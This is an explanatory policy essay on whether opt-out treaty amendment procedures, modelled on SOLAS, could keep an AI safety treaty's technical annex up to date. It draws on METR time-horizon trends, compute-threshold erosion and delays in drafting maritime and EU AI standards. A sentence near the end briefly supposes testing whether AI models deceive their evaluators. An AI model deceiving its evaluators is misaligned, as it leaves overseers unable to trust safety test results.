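# Opt-out amendment procedures and fast-changing AI safety requirements

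## How opt-out amendment procedures work

An opt-out amendment procedure is a treaty rule under which a change to the treaty binds every party that does not object by a deadline. Lawyers mostly call it tacit acceptance, since a government accepts the change by staying silent. Marciniak (2022), in *Procedura milczącej zgody (tacit acceptance)*, also lists the names "contracting out", "opting out" and "negative ratification". He repeats the usual account that the 1944 Chicago Convention on civil aviation was the first multilateral treaty with such a procedure.

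Governments tend to use opt-out procedures for technical annexes, the parts of treaties that hold detailed rules, lists and numbers. Examples include the fire-protection standards in a ship-safety treaty and the banned substances in a treaty on chemicals. These details go out of date, and collecting new signatures from every government for each update takes a long time.

An AI safety treaty would have the same problem, probably in a worse form. Its requirements would depend on numbers and tests that quickly go out of date, and if every revision needed ratification, the treaty would soon be regulating the AI of several years earlier. Researchers and advocates have published draft AI treaties, but states have not yet concluded one with technical safety requirements, so the evidence on whether opt-out procedures could keep such requirements current comes from other treaties, the drafts and domestic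 AI rules.

### Amendment by consent

The *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties*, the 1969 agreement on how states make, change and end treaties, supplies the rules that apply when a treaty has no amendment clause. States first adopt a change, which fixes its text. Under Article 9, adoption requires the consent of all the states drawing up the text, or a two-thirds vote if they are meeting in an international conference. The change becomes legally binding only when it enters into force, which happens once all of those states have consented to be bound, unless they agree otherwise. Consent usually means ratification, a formal act that many governments can perform only after parliament has approved the text or passed the laws it requires. Years can pass between adoption and entry into force, and opt-out procedures are meant to limit that delay.

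Under Article 40, an amending agreement does not bind a party that never ratifies it. Under Article 30, the new text then governs relations among the states that accepted it, while the old text still governs relations between the hold-out and everyone else. In a treaty with six parties, which form 15 pairs, the old text governs 5 pairs if one state stays out and 9 if two do, so a third of the members can keep most of the relationships under the old rules. Such splits do happen. The parties to the 2001 Stockholm Convention on persistent organic pollutants have added substances to its list several times, and by one count Australia had accepted none of the 20 additions.

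### The SOLAS timetable

Amendments to early shipping treaties took effect only once a set share of the parties, usually two thirds, had actively accepted them. According to *Conventions*, an overview by the International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN agency for shipping, governments amended the 1960 version of the Safety of Life at Sea convention (SOLAS) six times between 1966 and 1973, but none of those amendments gathered enough acceptances to enter into force. One reason was that once a treaty has many members, two thirds of them can be more than the number needed to bring the treaty itself into force. In 1974 governments adopted a new convention that included all of those amendments and, for most of the annex, counted silence as acceptance.

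The *International Convention for the Safety of Life at Sea* (1974) has thirteen short articles and a long annex, whose chapters cover subjects including hull construction, fire protection, radio, dangerous goods and nuclear ships. Article I makes the annex an integral part of the convention, so it is as binding as the articles. Article VIII, reprinted in i-law's *The Ratification of Maritime Conventions*, sets out the steps for amending the annex.

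A government that wants a change sends its proposal to the IMO's Secretary-General, who must circulate it at least six months before the Maritime Safety Committee considers it. All parties to the convention may take part in the committee's decision, including any that are not IMO members. Adoption requires a two-thirds majority of the parties present and voting, and at least a third of all parties must be present. SOLAS had 162 parties in May 2016, so 54 had to be present, and 36 votes could in principle have been enough to adopt an amendment.

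The Secretary-General then sends the adopted text to all parties. This opens the objection window, during which a party may object. The window lasts two years unless the committee, again by a two-thirds majority, sets a different period of at least one year. If the window closes without enough objections, the convention treats the amendment as accepted, and it enters into force six months later.

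An amendment can thus become binding 18 months after adoption at the earliest, or 24 months after governments first see the formal proposal, which circulates for six months before adoption. The 18 months consist of a 12-month window plus 6 months. With the default two-year window, the totals are 30 and 36 months.

In practice the committee stays close to the minimum. The IMO gives 18 to 24 months as the general range. The UK government's *Amendments to the International Convention for the Safety of Life at Sea* (2020) covers four amendments that the committee adopted between May 2008 and May 2011. Each took between just under 19 and about 19 and a half months to enter into force for the United Kingdom. All four took effect on a 1 January or a 1 July, so the few weeks above the minimum seem to come from rounding to a convenient date. Four cases from one treaty paper are a small sample, but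 they fit the IMO's range. The resolutions set the deadline for objections. For example, the amendments in one resolution from the committee's ninety-sixth session, printed in another UK government treaty paper (2020), are "deemed to have been accepted on 1 July 2019" unless more than a third of governments object before then.

Silence counts as acceptance only for amendments to the technical chapters. A change to the articles, or to the general provisions in Chapter I of the annex, still needs active acceptance by two thirds of the parties and binds only those that accept it. So when negotiators decide what to put in which chapter, they also decide which rules can be changed quickly years later. Unless it expressly provides otherwise, an amendment on the structure of ships also applies only to ships whose keels are laid, or that are at a similar stage of construction, on or after the date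 it enters into force. An AI treaty would likewise need to specify whether amendments apply to models that developers have already trained.

Some treaties allow changes to apply before the opt-out period ends. An emergency change takes effect at once and lapses unless the parties later approve it. Under provisional application, which Article 25 of the *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* allows, states agree to apply a treaty or an amendment before it formally enters into force.

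### Objections that exempt and objections that block

Under SOLAS, an objection can exempt a government from an amendment or help block the amendment for everyone. If one government objects within the window, it stays under the old rule and the amendment enters into force for everyone else. This is the opt-out that gives the procedure its name. The amendment fails for all parties if more than a third of them object, or if the objectors together hold at least half of the gross tonnage of the world's merchant fleet. The tonnage test measures a government's weight by its share of the activity the treaty regulates, so a handful of large shipping states could stop a change that most parties supported.

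Under some other treaties, a single objection blocks the change for all parties, which amounts to a unanimity rule that counts silence as a yes vote. Tacit acceptance can therefore give every party a veto or none, depending on the treaty.

SOLAS also lets any government exempt itself from an amendment temporarily by giving notice before the amendment enters into force. The exemption can last up to a year, or longer if the committee allowed for that at adoption. Ships carry certificates showing that they have passed inspection, and foreign port authorities normally accept these as proof. Under Article VIII, governments that accepted an amendment must keep honouring the certificates of a state with a temporary exemption, but they need not honour those of a state that objected outright, as far as the certificates relate to matters the amendment covers. An outright objection, though legal, can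 therefore cause problems for the objecting state's ships abroad.

When a state's objection exempts it from an amendment, the effect on other states depends on which state objects. A small flag state that keeps an older lifeboat standard does limited harm to other states. In an AI treaty, an objection would matter most if it came from one of the few states that host most frontier AI development and computing power, above all the United States and China.

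### How common the procedures are

SOLAS is a single, well-run treaty. A group of legal and political scholars read 691 multilateral environmental agreements signed between 1857 and 2015 and found rules on amendment in 335 of them, just under half. Many of these treaties have one procedure for the main text and another for the annexes, so the scholars counted 491 procedures in total, of which 163 applied only to annexes.

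The researchers coded each procedure by how the parties adopt a change, what must happen before it enters into force, and whom it then covers. Real treaties used 52 of the 124 combinations their scheme allowed. The researchers sorted these 52 into four types, according to how much power a single state has to block a change for everyone and to exempt itself from a change that goes ahead.

Under a Hard Veto, an amendment takes effect only after every party has consented, and it then binds them all. For example, amendments to an Arctic agreement on oil pollution enter into force 120 days after the last party has notified its approval. A Soft Veto also requires unanimity to adopt an amendment, but the amendment can take effect without a party that fails to ratify it. Amendments to the treaty on plant genetic resources for food and agriculture require consensus in its governing body, then ratification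 by two thirds of the parties, and bind only those that ratify. The researchers note that this invites empty promises, since a government can vote for a change it does not intend to accept.

In a Soft Majority procedure, no single state can block an amendment, but any state can opt out of it. A Hard Majority procedure has no opt-out, so a state in the minority must accept the amendment or leave the treaty, or in 16 of the procedures is bound without having agreed. Under the International Tropical Timber Agreement, members that have not ratified an amendment within 90 days of its reaching the required support cease to be parties.

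| Type | Can one state block the change? | Can one state stay out and remain a party? | Share of the 491 procedures | Average amendments per treaty | Median number of parties |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard Veto | Yes | No | about a third | 0.87 | 8 |
| Soft Veto | Yes, at adoption | Yes | 20% | 0.62 | 13 |
| Soft Majority | No | Yes | 39% | 2.75 | 38 |
| Hard Majority | No | No | 6% | 1.40 | 30 |

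Among the environmental treaty procedures written only for annexes, 53% were Soft Majority. The SOLAS annex procedure is outside this set but has the same features: two thirds can adopt an amendment, blocking one takes many states, and any state that objects is exempt.

Governments also amended treaties with Soft Majority procedures the most, 2.75 times on average, compared with 1.42 for all treaties with an amendment procedure and 0.10 for treaties with none. These averages don't prove that easier procedures produce more up-to-date treaties, because the survey is mostly descriptive and the Soft Majority treaties differ in other ways. They have far more members, and governments may have given easier procedures to treaties they already expected to revise often. The averages also don't measure how long amendments took, so even a frequently amended treaty could have needed years for each change.

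The Soft Majority category includes both procedures in which a state is bound if it stays silent and procedures in which it is bound only if it ratifies. The UN climate convention, for example, belongs to the category, although its amendments bind only the parties that have explicitly accepted them. The 53% figure therefore covers all majority procedures that let a state avoid being bound, and only some of these use tacit acceptance in the strict sense.

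The researchers found no shift over time towards the easier types; the median signature date is 1993 or 1994 for every type. They also found that treaties involving a major power tend towards the Hard Veto.

### What an AI annex might hold

An AI safety treaty that followed the SOLAS pattern would put lasting duties, such as testing powerful models before release, in its articles and the details of those duties in its annex. The most obvious detail is a compute threshold, the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used in training above which the treaty would cover a model. The threshold would need revision because developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from fewer operations. If the treaty tracked computing hardware, its register of specialised chips would need a new entry with each hardware generation.

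The annex might also specify which evaluations a developer must run, under what conditions, and what result triggers a further duty. For example, a limit could refer to a model's time horizon, which is the length of task, measured in skilled-human working time, that the model completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. A test stops being useful once every new model passes it. The annex would probably include definitions too, because the definition of a "training run" determines which operations count towards the threshold. Governments may resist putting all of this in the annex, which is easier to change, because a threshold can determine which of their companies the treaty covers.

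The treaty closest to this subject, the Council of Europe's Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence, has no such annex. The Council, a human-rights organisation of 46 states separate from the European Union, opened the convention for signature in Vilnius on 5 September 2024. The text, which the European Commission's *Annexes to the Proposal for a Council Decision* (2025) reproduces, consists of a preamble and 36 articles of general obligations. Article 16 has parties require testing "where appropriate" before first use and after significant modification, and lets each party choose the method. The convention does not cover national defence. It also excludes research and development on systems not yet available for use, unless the testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. Much of what a safety treaty would regulate, such as training a model before its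 release, therefore falls largely outside the convention.

The convention's amendment rule is nearly the opposite of tacit acceptance. A party, the Conference of the Parties or the Council of Europe's Committee of Ministers may propose a change. The Conference gives its opinion on proposals from the other two, and the Committee of Ministers decides whether to approve the text. Under Article 28, the amendment then enters into force on the thirtieth day after all parties have notified their acceptance. There is no deadline, so one government that doesn't reply holds up the change for everyone. In the survey's terms, this is a Hard Veto. It applies even to the definition of an AI system in Article 2. The preamble leaves room for further instruments on specific issues, so the parties could in principle negotiate a separate protocol with a technical annex and a faster rule for changing it.

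## How far AI moves during an objection window

A SOLAS amendment takes at least 18 months to get from adoption to entry into force. For lifeboats that delay usually does little harm. For AI, the harm depends on how much the technology changes in the meantime. If some measure of AI ability doubles every D months, a delay of T months contains T/D doublings, so the measure grows by a factor of

2^(T/D)

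The best-known measure of this kind is the time horizon, which comes from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. METR pays skilled programmers, machine-learning engineers and cybersecurity specialists to do a set of tasks, and averages the times of those who succeed. An AI model then attempts each task six times. METR fits a curve that predicts the model's chance of success from the human time, and the 50% time horizon is the human time at which the predicted chance is 50%.

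*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), which introduced the metric, estimated a doubling time of about seven months since 2019 and noted that growth might have sped up since 2024. With a larger set of tasks, METR (2026) got 196 days for the whole period, still close to seven months, but 131 days for models since 2023 and 89 days for models since 2024. Seven months and four months are therefore reasonable slow and fast cases.

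| Delay | Growth if horizons double every 4 months | Growth if horizons double every 7 months |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 1.2x | 1.1x |
| 3 months | 1.7x | 1.3x |
| 12 months | 8x | 3.3x |
| 18 months | 23x | 5.9x |
| 24 months | 64x | 11x |

If the 89-day rate continued, the growth over 18 months would be about 73x.

Suppose the best model has a time horizon of two hours when states adopt an amendment that imposes extra duties on any model that reaches eight hours. Eight hours is two doublings away. If the horizon doubles every four months, developers reach it in eight months, and the duties take effect ten months late. To have the duties in place for the first eight-hour model, states would have had to adopt the amendment when the best horizon was about 20 minutes. If the horizon doubles every seven months, the duties still take effect four months late.

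Horizons have grown at the faster rate before. The American developer Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025 and Claude Opus 4.5 that November. METR estimated in January 2026 that their horizons were 60 and 320 minutes, a 5.3-fold increase in nine months, or a doubling every 3.7 months.

Adopting amendments more often would help only to a limited extent. If states adopted a new package every year and each took 18 months to enter into force, the newest binding rules would be 18 months old when they took effect and 30 months old just before the next package replaced them. If the frontier doubled every four months, it would over that period be 23 to 181 times its level when states agreed the rules.

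Shortening the delay helps much more. Cutting it from 18 months to three would remove most of the mismatch, but METR could hardly detect the benefit of a further cut to one month. Time horizons grow by a factor of 1.3 to 1.7 over three months, which is less than the uncertainty in a single measurement. METR's confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.5, for example, runs from 170 to 729 minutes.

### How much weight the numbers can bear

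A small error in the doubling time becomes a large error in projected growth over 18 months. METR's confidence interval for the doubling time since 2023 is 107 to 161 days, which means the time horizon would grow by 11x to 35x in that period. The trend seems to hold under different methods. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalyzes it while allowing for uncertainty in how long tasks take humans, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation.

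The horizons themselves are less certain, which matters if a treaty uses one as a legal limit. ErnestScribbler found that a systematic error the size of the normal spread between people would move them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, or almost five months of progress at the four-month rate. The estimates also depend on the test. When METR replaced and corrected some of its tasks in January 2026, its estimate for OpenAI's GPT-5 rose from 138 to 214 minutes, and its estimate for one version of GPT-4 fell by 57%. That revision alone would have moved GPT-5 past a three-hour treaty limit.

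METR also warns on its tracker that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with that set of tasks. Only 31 of the 228 tasks take people eight hours or longer, and METR had timed people on five of those and relied on estimates for the rest. In November 2026 METR published an update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), whose full title adds that those capabilities "are getting harder to measure". The update adds much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review. Some abilities continued to improve exponentially, but models were weaker where the work needed judgment. For example, METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of the evaluations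 useful.

Even a perfectly measured 23x would not mean that models had become 23 times more capable. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-estimated the horizons without assuming that a task's difficulty for AI rises linearly with the logarithm of human time. Fithian found that difficulty is nearly flat for tasks that take humans between about 2 and 30 minutes. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, objects more broadly that no existing scale of AI ability has equal steps, as a thermometer does, so none can show "how much better" one model is than another.

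Benchmark tasks are also tidier than ordinary work. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the writer Ramez Naam compares METR-style forecasts with data that OpenAI and Google have published about their own researchers' use of AI. He estimates that models succeed 80% of the time on tasks of about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI, while the forecasts give task lengths 41 and 33 times longer, respectively. The OpenAI estimate includes Naam's own upward adjustment for ambiguous tasks and faulty tools. He also finds that the task length at OpenAI grew much more slowly from June to October 2026 than the forecasts implied.

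OpenAI's data show faster growth at lower success rates. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* reports that between March and October 2026 the share of such tasks that agents completed on their own rose from 23% to 46%. For tasks of four to eight hours, it rose from 13% to 35%. October's agents therefore completed a larger share of the longer tasks than March's agents did of tasks half as long, which implies more than one doubling in seven months. OpenAI cautions that its researchers may have changed which tasks they gave to agents as the models improved. The evidence from real work therefore supports something like the seven-month column for rough, supervised work, and perhaps slower growth for work that has to be reliable.

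Other indices rise more steadily than time horizons. The research group Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into its Epoch Capabilities Index. iXBT's *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) reports a rise of 14 points a year since late 2024, and 16.4 points a year since August 2025 on OpenAI's internal version of the index. Naam cites a rule of thumb that five points correspond to one doubling of the 80% time horizon, so a steady rise on the index can go with exponential growth in horizons. At 14 points a year, the horizon would double about every 4.3 months, though Naam doubts that such conversions predict real work.

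Forecasters disagree about whether the pace will last. A post from early 2026, *metr time horizons now 10x year*, estimated that time horizons were growing about tenfold a year, up from about threefold before 2024. It predicted that growth would slow again in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for good results, uses a large share of computing budgets. Even at threefold growth a year, horizons would increase about fivefold in 18 months.

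Some evidence also suggests that AI progress is accelerating. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), based on 11 weeks inside the company, estimated that Anthropic's own version of the Epoch index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* gives the confidence interval as 1.5 to 2.8. METR attributes most of the acceleration to Anthropic's use of AI in its research. If time horizons sped up as much as the index, they would double about 8.6 times during an 18-month delay instead of 4.5 times, and grow about 375x instead of 23x.

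That condition is very uncertain. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) notes METR's caveats, including that the index covers tasks that are easy to check and that growth from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes a sceptic who complained that the report "is missing too much".

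A longer time horizon also doesn't necessarily mean more danger. Time horizons don't measure how long a model can act on its own, and METR's tasks come mainly from software, machine learning and cybersecurity. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) extended the method to areas such as self-driving, and METR reports similar exponential trends but very different horizons in those areas. A 23-fold increase in the software horizon could make a model capable of running a serious cyberattack, or could barely change how useful it is to someone making a biological weapon. The table is best read as an estimate of how quickly a limit based on time horizons would go out of date.

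### What happens to a fixed compute threshold

If algorithms become E times more efficient each year, a compute threshold must fall by a factor of E^(T/12) over T months to keep covering models of the same ability. Over 18 months, it must fall about fivefold if E = 3 (3^1.5 ≈ 5.2) and about fifteenfold if E = 6 (6^1.5 ≈ 14.7).

The lower rate is close to an estimate published by Epoch AI researchers in 2024, that the compute needed for a given level of language-model performance halves about every eight months. The higher rate is an assumption, but a faster pace than the 2024 estimate is plausible. Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* quotes a METR employee who, speaking personally, says that a very large part of the recent acceleration appears to come from compute efficiency.

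A draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American nonprofit, would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP and require approval and monitoring for runs between 10^22 and 10^24 (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*). Scher and colleagues note that DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP to train and gpt-oss-120B about 5 × 10^24, so the ban would cover both models if developers trained them again. But if efficiency tripled every year, after 18 months a developer could produce a model as capable as gpt-oss-120B with just under 10^24 FLOP, which the ban would not cover. A slightly lower limit would cover that model again, but to keep covering everything the original limit covered, states would have to lower it to about 1.9 × 10^23 FLOP, or to 6.8 × 10^22 if efficiency grew sixfold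 every year.

Scher and colleagues expect this problem. They would let the parties change the thresholds after the agreement takes effect. They would also restrict research on better algorithms, which would slow the erosion if the restrictions worked. Without them, the 10^24 limit would have to fall below 10^22, where monitoring starts, after about four years at the threefold rate and two and a half years at the sixfold rate.

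Whether a threshold should fall depends on its purpose. If states want to catch every model above a fixed level of danger, the threshold has to fall as algorithms improve. If they want to cover only the few largest models, it may have to rise, because developers keep spending more compute on their biggest runs. Governments that agree on a threshold without agreeing on its purpose could propose amendments in opposite directions.

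### How often rulemakers have revised AI rules

Domestic rules and company policies show how often people change AI rules when they can do so quickly. The main examples are US export limits on advanced chips, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (a public commitment about the safeguards it will apply as its models become more capable) and the compute thresholds in American and European rules.

| Rule | Main dates | Interval between changes |
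|---|---|---|
| US chip export limits | 7 October 2022; 17 October 2023; 2 December 2024; 13 January 2025; 13 May 2025; January 2026 | 12, 13.5, 1.5, 4 and 8 months |
| Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy | Version 1.0, 19 September 2023; 2.0, 15 October 2024; 2.1, 31 March 2025; 2.2, 14 May 2025; 3.0, 24 February 2026 | 13, 5.5, 1.5 and 9.5 months |
| US federal reporting threshold, 10^26 FLOP | President Biden's executive order, 30 October 2023; President Trump's revocation, 20 January 2025 | No change to the number in 15 months |
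| EU AI Act threshold, 10^25 FLOP | Political agreement, December 2023; duties begin, 2 August 2025 | No change to the number in 20 months |

The export limits and Anthropic's policy changed every seven or eight months on average. Under the SOLAS timetable, version 2.0 of Anthropic's policy would have entered into force in April 2026, after the company had replaced it three times.

The 2022 US chip rule covered chips that were both powerful and able to exchange data with other chips above a set speed. The American chipmaker Nvidia then sold Chinese customers versions with slower connections, the A800 and H800. The US government first changed the limits in October 2023, when it dropped the connection test and based them on processing performance. The new rule took effect a month later. Had the change been a treaty amendment with an 18-month delay, those sales could have continued until April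 2025.

However, a high number of revisions doesn't prove that rulemakers were keeping up with technology. The January 2025 export rule set country-by-country limits on chip sales. In May, two days before most companies had to comply, the next administration announced that it would scrap them. In January 2026 the government eased its policy on some chip sales to China. These changes reflect politics at least as much as advances in hardware. Parties to a treaty would also have to agree with one another, whereas the US government and Anthropic could each act alone.

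The compute thresholds stayed fixed while algorithms improved. Adjusting for that improvement over the 20 months between the EU's political agreement and the start of the duties would have lowered the 10^25 threshold to about 1.6 × 10^24 at the threefold annual rate, or 5 × 10^23 at the sixfold rate. The European Commission can change the figure without a new law but left it at 10^25, so a fast procedure doesn't guarantee that officials will use it.

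### Which requirements go out of date fastest

Some parts of an AI treaty would need revision much sooner than others, and test methods would need it soonest. METR published its original set of tasks in March 2025, enlarged it in January 2026 and added much longer tasks in November 2026. If a treaty annex had named the original set and states had adopted each replacement on the day METR published it, the January 2026 version would not have become binding until July 2027, eight months after METR added the longer tasks.

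| Requirement | What makes it go out of date | Likely need for revision |
|---|---|---|
| Test tasks and scoring methods | Models pass all the tasks, or testers find errors | Within a year |
| Limits based on test results | Ability grows, and new tests change the scores | Within a year |
| Compute thresholds | Algorithms become more efficient | About once a year |
| Limits on unmonitored chips | New chips are faster, and each operation achieves more | Every one to three years |
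| Chip registers | Manufacturers release new products | New entries every year or two; the duty to register lasts |
| Inspection and reporting duties | Developers change where and how they train models | Rarely |

The intervals in the table are rough judgments, and the rows affect one another. Scher and colleagues, for example, would ban groups of more than 16 H100s (a standard Nvidia AI chip), or their equivalent, outside monitored facilities. If each chip performs about 10^15 operations a second, 16 of them need around two years to reach the original compute threshold of 10^24 FLOP, so a group that small poses little threat to it. If the threshold has to fall to 6.8 × 10^22 FLOP, the same chips reach it in about seven weeks. Each cut in the compute threshold would therefore strengthen the case for lowering the chip limit too.

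Inspection rights are much less affected by AI progress. A right to enter a data centre and check how its chips are being used stays useful when the chips are faster and the models more capable. Under the same draft, inspectors would initially have continuous physical access to the chips while states worked on tamper-resistant monitoring built into the hardware. The right to inspect would stay the same when the inspection method changed. An 18-month delay would do little harm to amendments on inspection rights, but a compute threshold would lose most of its original coverage in that time unless the annex lowered it automatically.

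## Time spent drafting before the window opens

The 18-month minimum under SOLAS starts at adoption, so it excludes the time governments need to write and agree on a rule. For a new rule, that work can take much longer than the objection window, as with the IMO's code for autonomous ships and the European standards for the EU AI Act.

### The code for autonomous ships

The IMO's Maritime Safety Committee took up autonomous ships at its ninety-eighth session, in June 2017. In 2018 the IMO's safety, legal and facilitation committees began checking how existing treaties applied to these ships, according to the U.S. Coast Guard's *Adoption of the International Code* (2026).

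The safety committee adopted the International Code of Safety for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships in May 2026, almost nine years after work on it began. The code covers cargo ships that navigate by computer or that people control remotely, and it keeps the master responsible for the ship even when not on board. It could take effect on 1 July 2026, less than six weeks after the session ended, because it is not mandatory and no government had to accept it.

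A binding version will take years longer. Under the schedule in IMO's *New international framework will regulate ships* (2026), governments will try out the voluntary code, the IMO will develop the mandatory one in 2028, the committee will adopt it by 1 July 2030, and it will enter into force on 1 January 2032 through a new SOLAS chapter. The shipping news site gCaptain (2026) calls this timetable compressed by the industry's standards.

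IMO's *Report of the Maritime Safety Committee on Its 111th Session* records that several delegations called the dates unrealistic and suggested entry into force in 2036 rather than 2032. The working group conceded that 2032 was ambitious but kept 2030 as the target for adoption, with the option of revisiting it. The group also ran out of time to plan how governments would collect experience with the voluntary code, so the committee will take that up in December 2026.

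### The four-year cycle for SOLAS amendments

The delegations probably suggested 2036, rather than 2033 or 2034, because SOLAS amendments normally enter into force only once every four years. IMO's *Guidance on Entry into Force of Amendments to the 1974 SOLAS Convention* (2014) set 1 January 2020 as the first date, so the next are 2028, 2032 and 2036. The committee had followed such a cycle before but let it lapse, which is why amendments from 2008 to 2011 could take effect in under 20 months. It reinstated the cycle in May 2014.

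The committee must adopt an amendment at least 18 months before a cycle date to meet it. An amendment that misses the cut-off is held until the next date, so the delay after adoption ranges from 18 months to about 66. If the committee adopted amendments at a steady rate, the average delay would be 42 months, more than twice the legal minimum.

Amendments take varying amounts of time to take effect after they are adopted. In June 2025 the committee adopted new rules on how harbour pilots board ships, which take effect on 1 January 2028, 30 months later. Amendments adopted in May 2026, just before the cut-off, take effect on the same day, after only 19 months. In December 2026 the committee will consider changes to a ship-tracking system, which under the guidance would normally have to wait until 2032.

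The cycle also leaves no room for delay in the autonomous ships schedule. The target adoption date of 1 July 2030 is the last that allows entry into force in 2032, so if the committee adopted the code one session late, ships would not have to comply until 2036.

Some of this waiting looks like part of the objection window, although governments don't need the time to decide whether to object. The convention fixes the gap between acceptance and entry into force at six months, so the committee sets a later deadline for objections when it wants to delay entry into force until a later cycle date. Amendments from its ninety-sixth session, in May 2016, had a deadline of 1 July 2019, which gave governments more than three years to object.

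The guidance allows exceptions to the four-year cycle for urgent cases. One is a serious accident or near miss where similar incidents are likely to affect much of the world's fleet and existing rules are missing or inadequate. Another is a change in other regulators' rules that the committee can't deal with in any other way within the cycle. The convention's 18-month minimum still applies in these cases. The cycle doesn't cover codes with their own timetable, such as the one on dangerous goods.

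An AI treaty would need an exception that evaluation results could trigger. The most predictable reason for an urgent change is that new models pass a limit earlier than governments expected, and an exception that depends on accidents would not cover that.

### The European standards for the AI Act

The EU AI Act sets duties for "high-risk" AI systems in general terms, and technical standards fill in the details. Companies don't have to follow the standards. But once the European Commission publishes a reference to a standard in the EU's Official Journal, the law presumes that a system conforming to that standard meets the duties it covers.

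The Commission proposed the Act in April 2021, and the standards organisations CEN and CENELEC set up a joint committee on AI the same year. In 2023 the Commission formally asked them to deliver the standards by 30 April 2025, but they missed the deadline. A post on the Substack newsletter adamleonsmith attributes the delay to the complexity of the work, limited resources, requirements with no counterpart in existing international standards, and the need to build consensus in one of the largest and most diverse European standards committees in memory.

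By October 2025, CEN and CENELEC were aiming to have the standards ready by the end of 2026. *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) describes two emergency measures. A small group of experts would finish six of the most delayed drafts, and a standard could skip its final vote if the public consultation went well. Comments from that consultation would then be left for the standard's next version. The law firm CMS reports that several committee members warned that the shortcuts could undermine consensus and have serious unintended consequences.

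The first standard, EN 18286, describes how a company should organise its work to comply with the Act. It is mainly for organisations in any sector that put high-risk AI systems on the market or into service, according to iTeh Standards' *Artificial intelligence*. CEN and CENELEC adopted it on 12 July 2026, more than 14 months after the original deadline, and the reference to it took effect on 14 October, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*.

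By then the EU had postponed the duties. Under the original Act, the duties for systems used in areas such as hiring, education and border control would have begun on 2 August 2026, ten weeks before the first standard had legal effect. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) moved that date to 2 December 2027. It also moved the duties for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices, from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028. The regulation entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the first duties would have begun. Its preamble lists late standards, late guidance and the slow creation of national authorities as reasons, so faster drafting alone might not have kept the original dates.

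A treaty annex could have the same problem if it required developers to follow a testing standard that another body had not yet written. States could adopt the annex on time and still have nothing to enforce.

### Where the time went

The table splits both histories into stages. For ships, the dates after 2026 are the IMO's plans and assume the shortest possible objection window. The European column ends when the duties for areas such as hiring begin, because the standard itself never becomes compulsory.

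| Stage | Autonomous ships code | First AI Act standard |
|---|---|---|
| Drafting, including trial use | June 2017 to January 2030: 150 months (86%) | April 2021 to about November 2025: 54 months (68%) |
| Adoption, including formal circulation or consultation | January to July 2030: 6 months (3%) | About November 2025 to October 2026: 11.5 months (15%) |
| Objection window | July 2030 to July 2031: 12 months (7%) | None |
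| Waiting for the rule to bind | July 2031 to January 2032: 6 months (3%) | October 2026 to December 2027: 13.5 months (17%) |
| Total | 174 months | 79 months |

The objection window is not the main source of delay in either case. If the IMO abolished it for the ships code, the total would fall from 14.5 years to 13.5. The European standard had no objection window and still took more than five years to go from the Commission's proposal to legal effect.

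The shares depend on the start date used. Some of the work on ships was a review of existing treaties rather than drafting, and the European committee began before it had a formal request. Counting from the 2023 request would reduce the European drafting share to about half.

More importantly, both are first versions of new rules, while opt-out procedures mostly update existing ones. An ordinary SOLAS amendment is a closer comparison. In June 2025 the committee approved draft rules for a more secure radio system that lets ships exchange data. It adopted them in May 2026, the objection deadline is 1 July 2027, and they enter into force on 1 January 2028. The amendment therefore spends about 11 months between approval and adoption, 13 in the objection window and 6 waiting to enter into force. The window is the longest stage, at over 40% of the total, though the total excludes specialists' work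 before June 2025.

Drafting a revised compute threshold would probably be more like drafting the radio rules than the ships code. If experts took three months to agree on a new number and the SOLAS minimums then applied, the change would take 27 months, with drafting taking up 11% of that time and the objection window 44%. Drafting a new method for testing whether models deceive their evaluators would be closer to drafting the European standards, because experts would first have to work out what to measure. A shorter objection window would therefore speed up changes to numbers a lot, but new kinds of test much less.

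### Why bodies that can vote still seek consensus

The Maritime Safety Committee can adopt an amendment by a two-thirds vote, but governments settle most disagreements before the text gets that far. In May 2026 the committee considered nine sets of amendments to binding rules, and eight drew no comments. South Korea suggested changes to the ninth, which covered the radio rules, and the committee broadly agreed.

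One reason is that an amendment can win the vote and still be blocked during the objection window. More than a third of the parties to SOLAS, or a few governments that together have half the world's tonnage, can stop it for everyone by objecting. A majority that ignores a large minority could see its amendment fail a year later.

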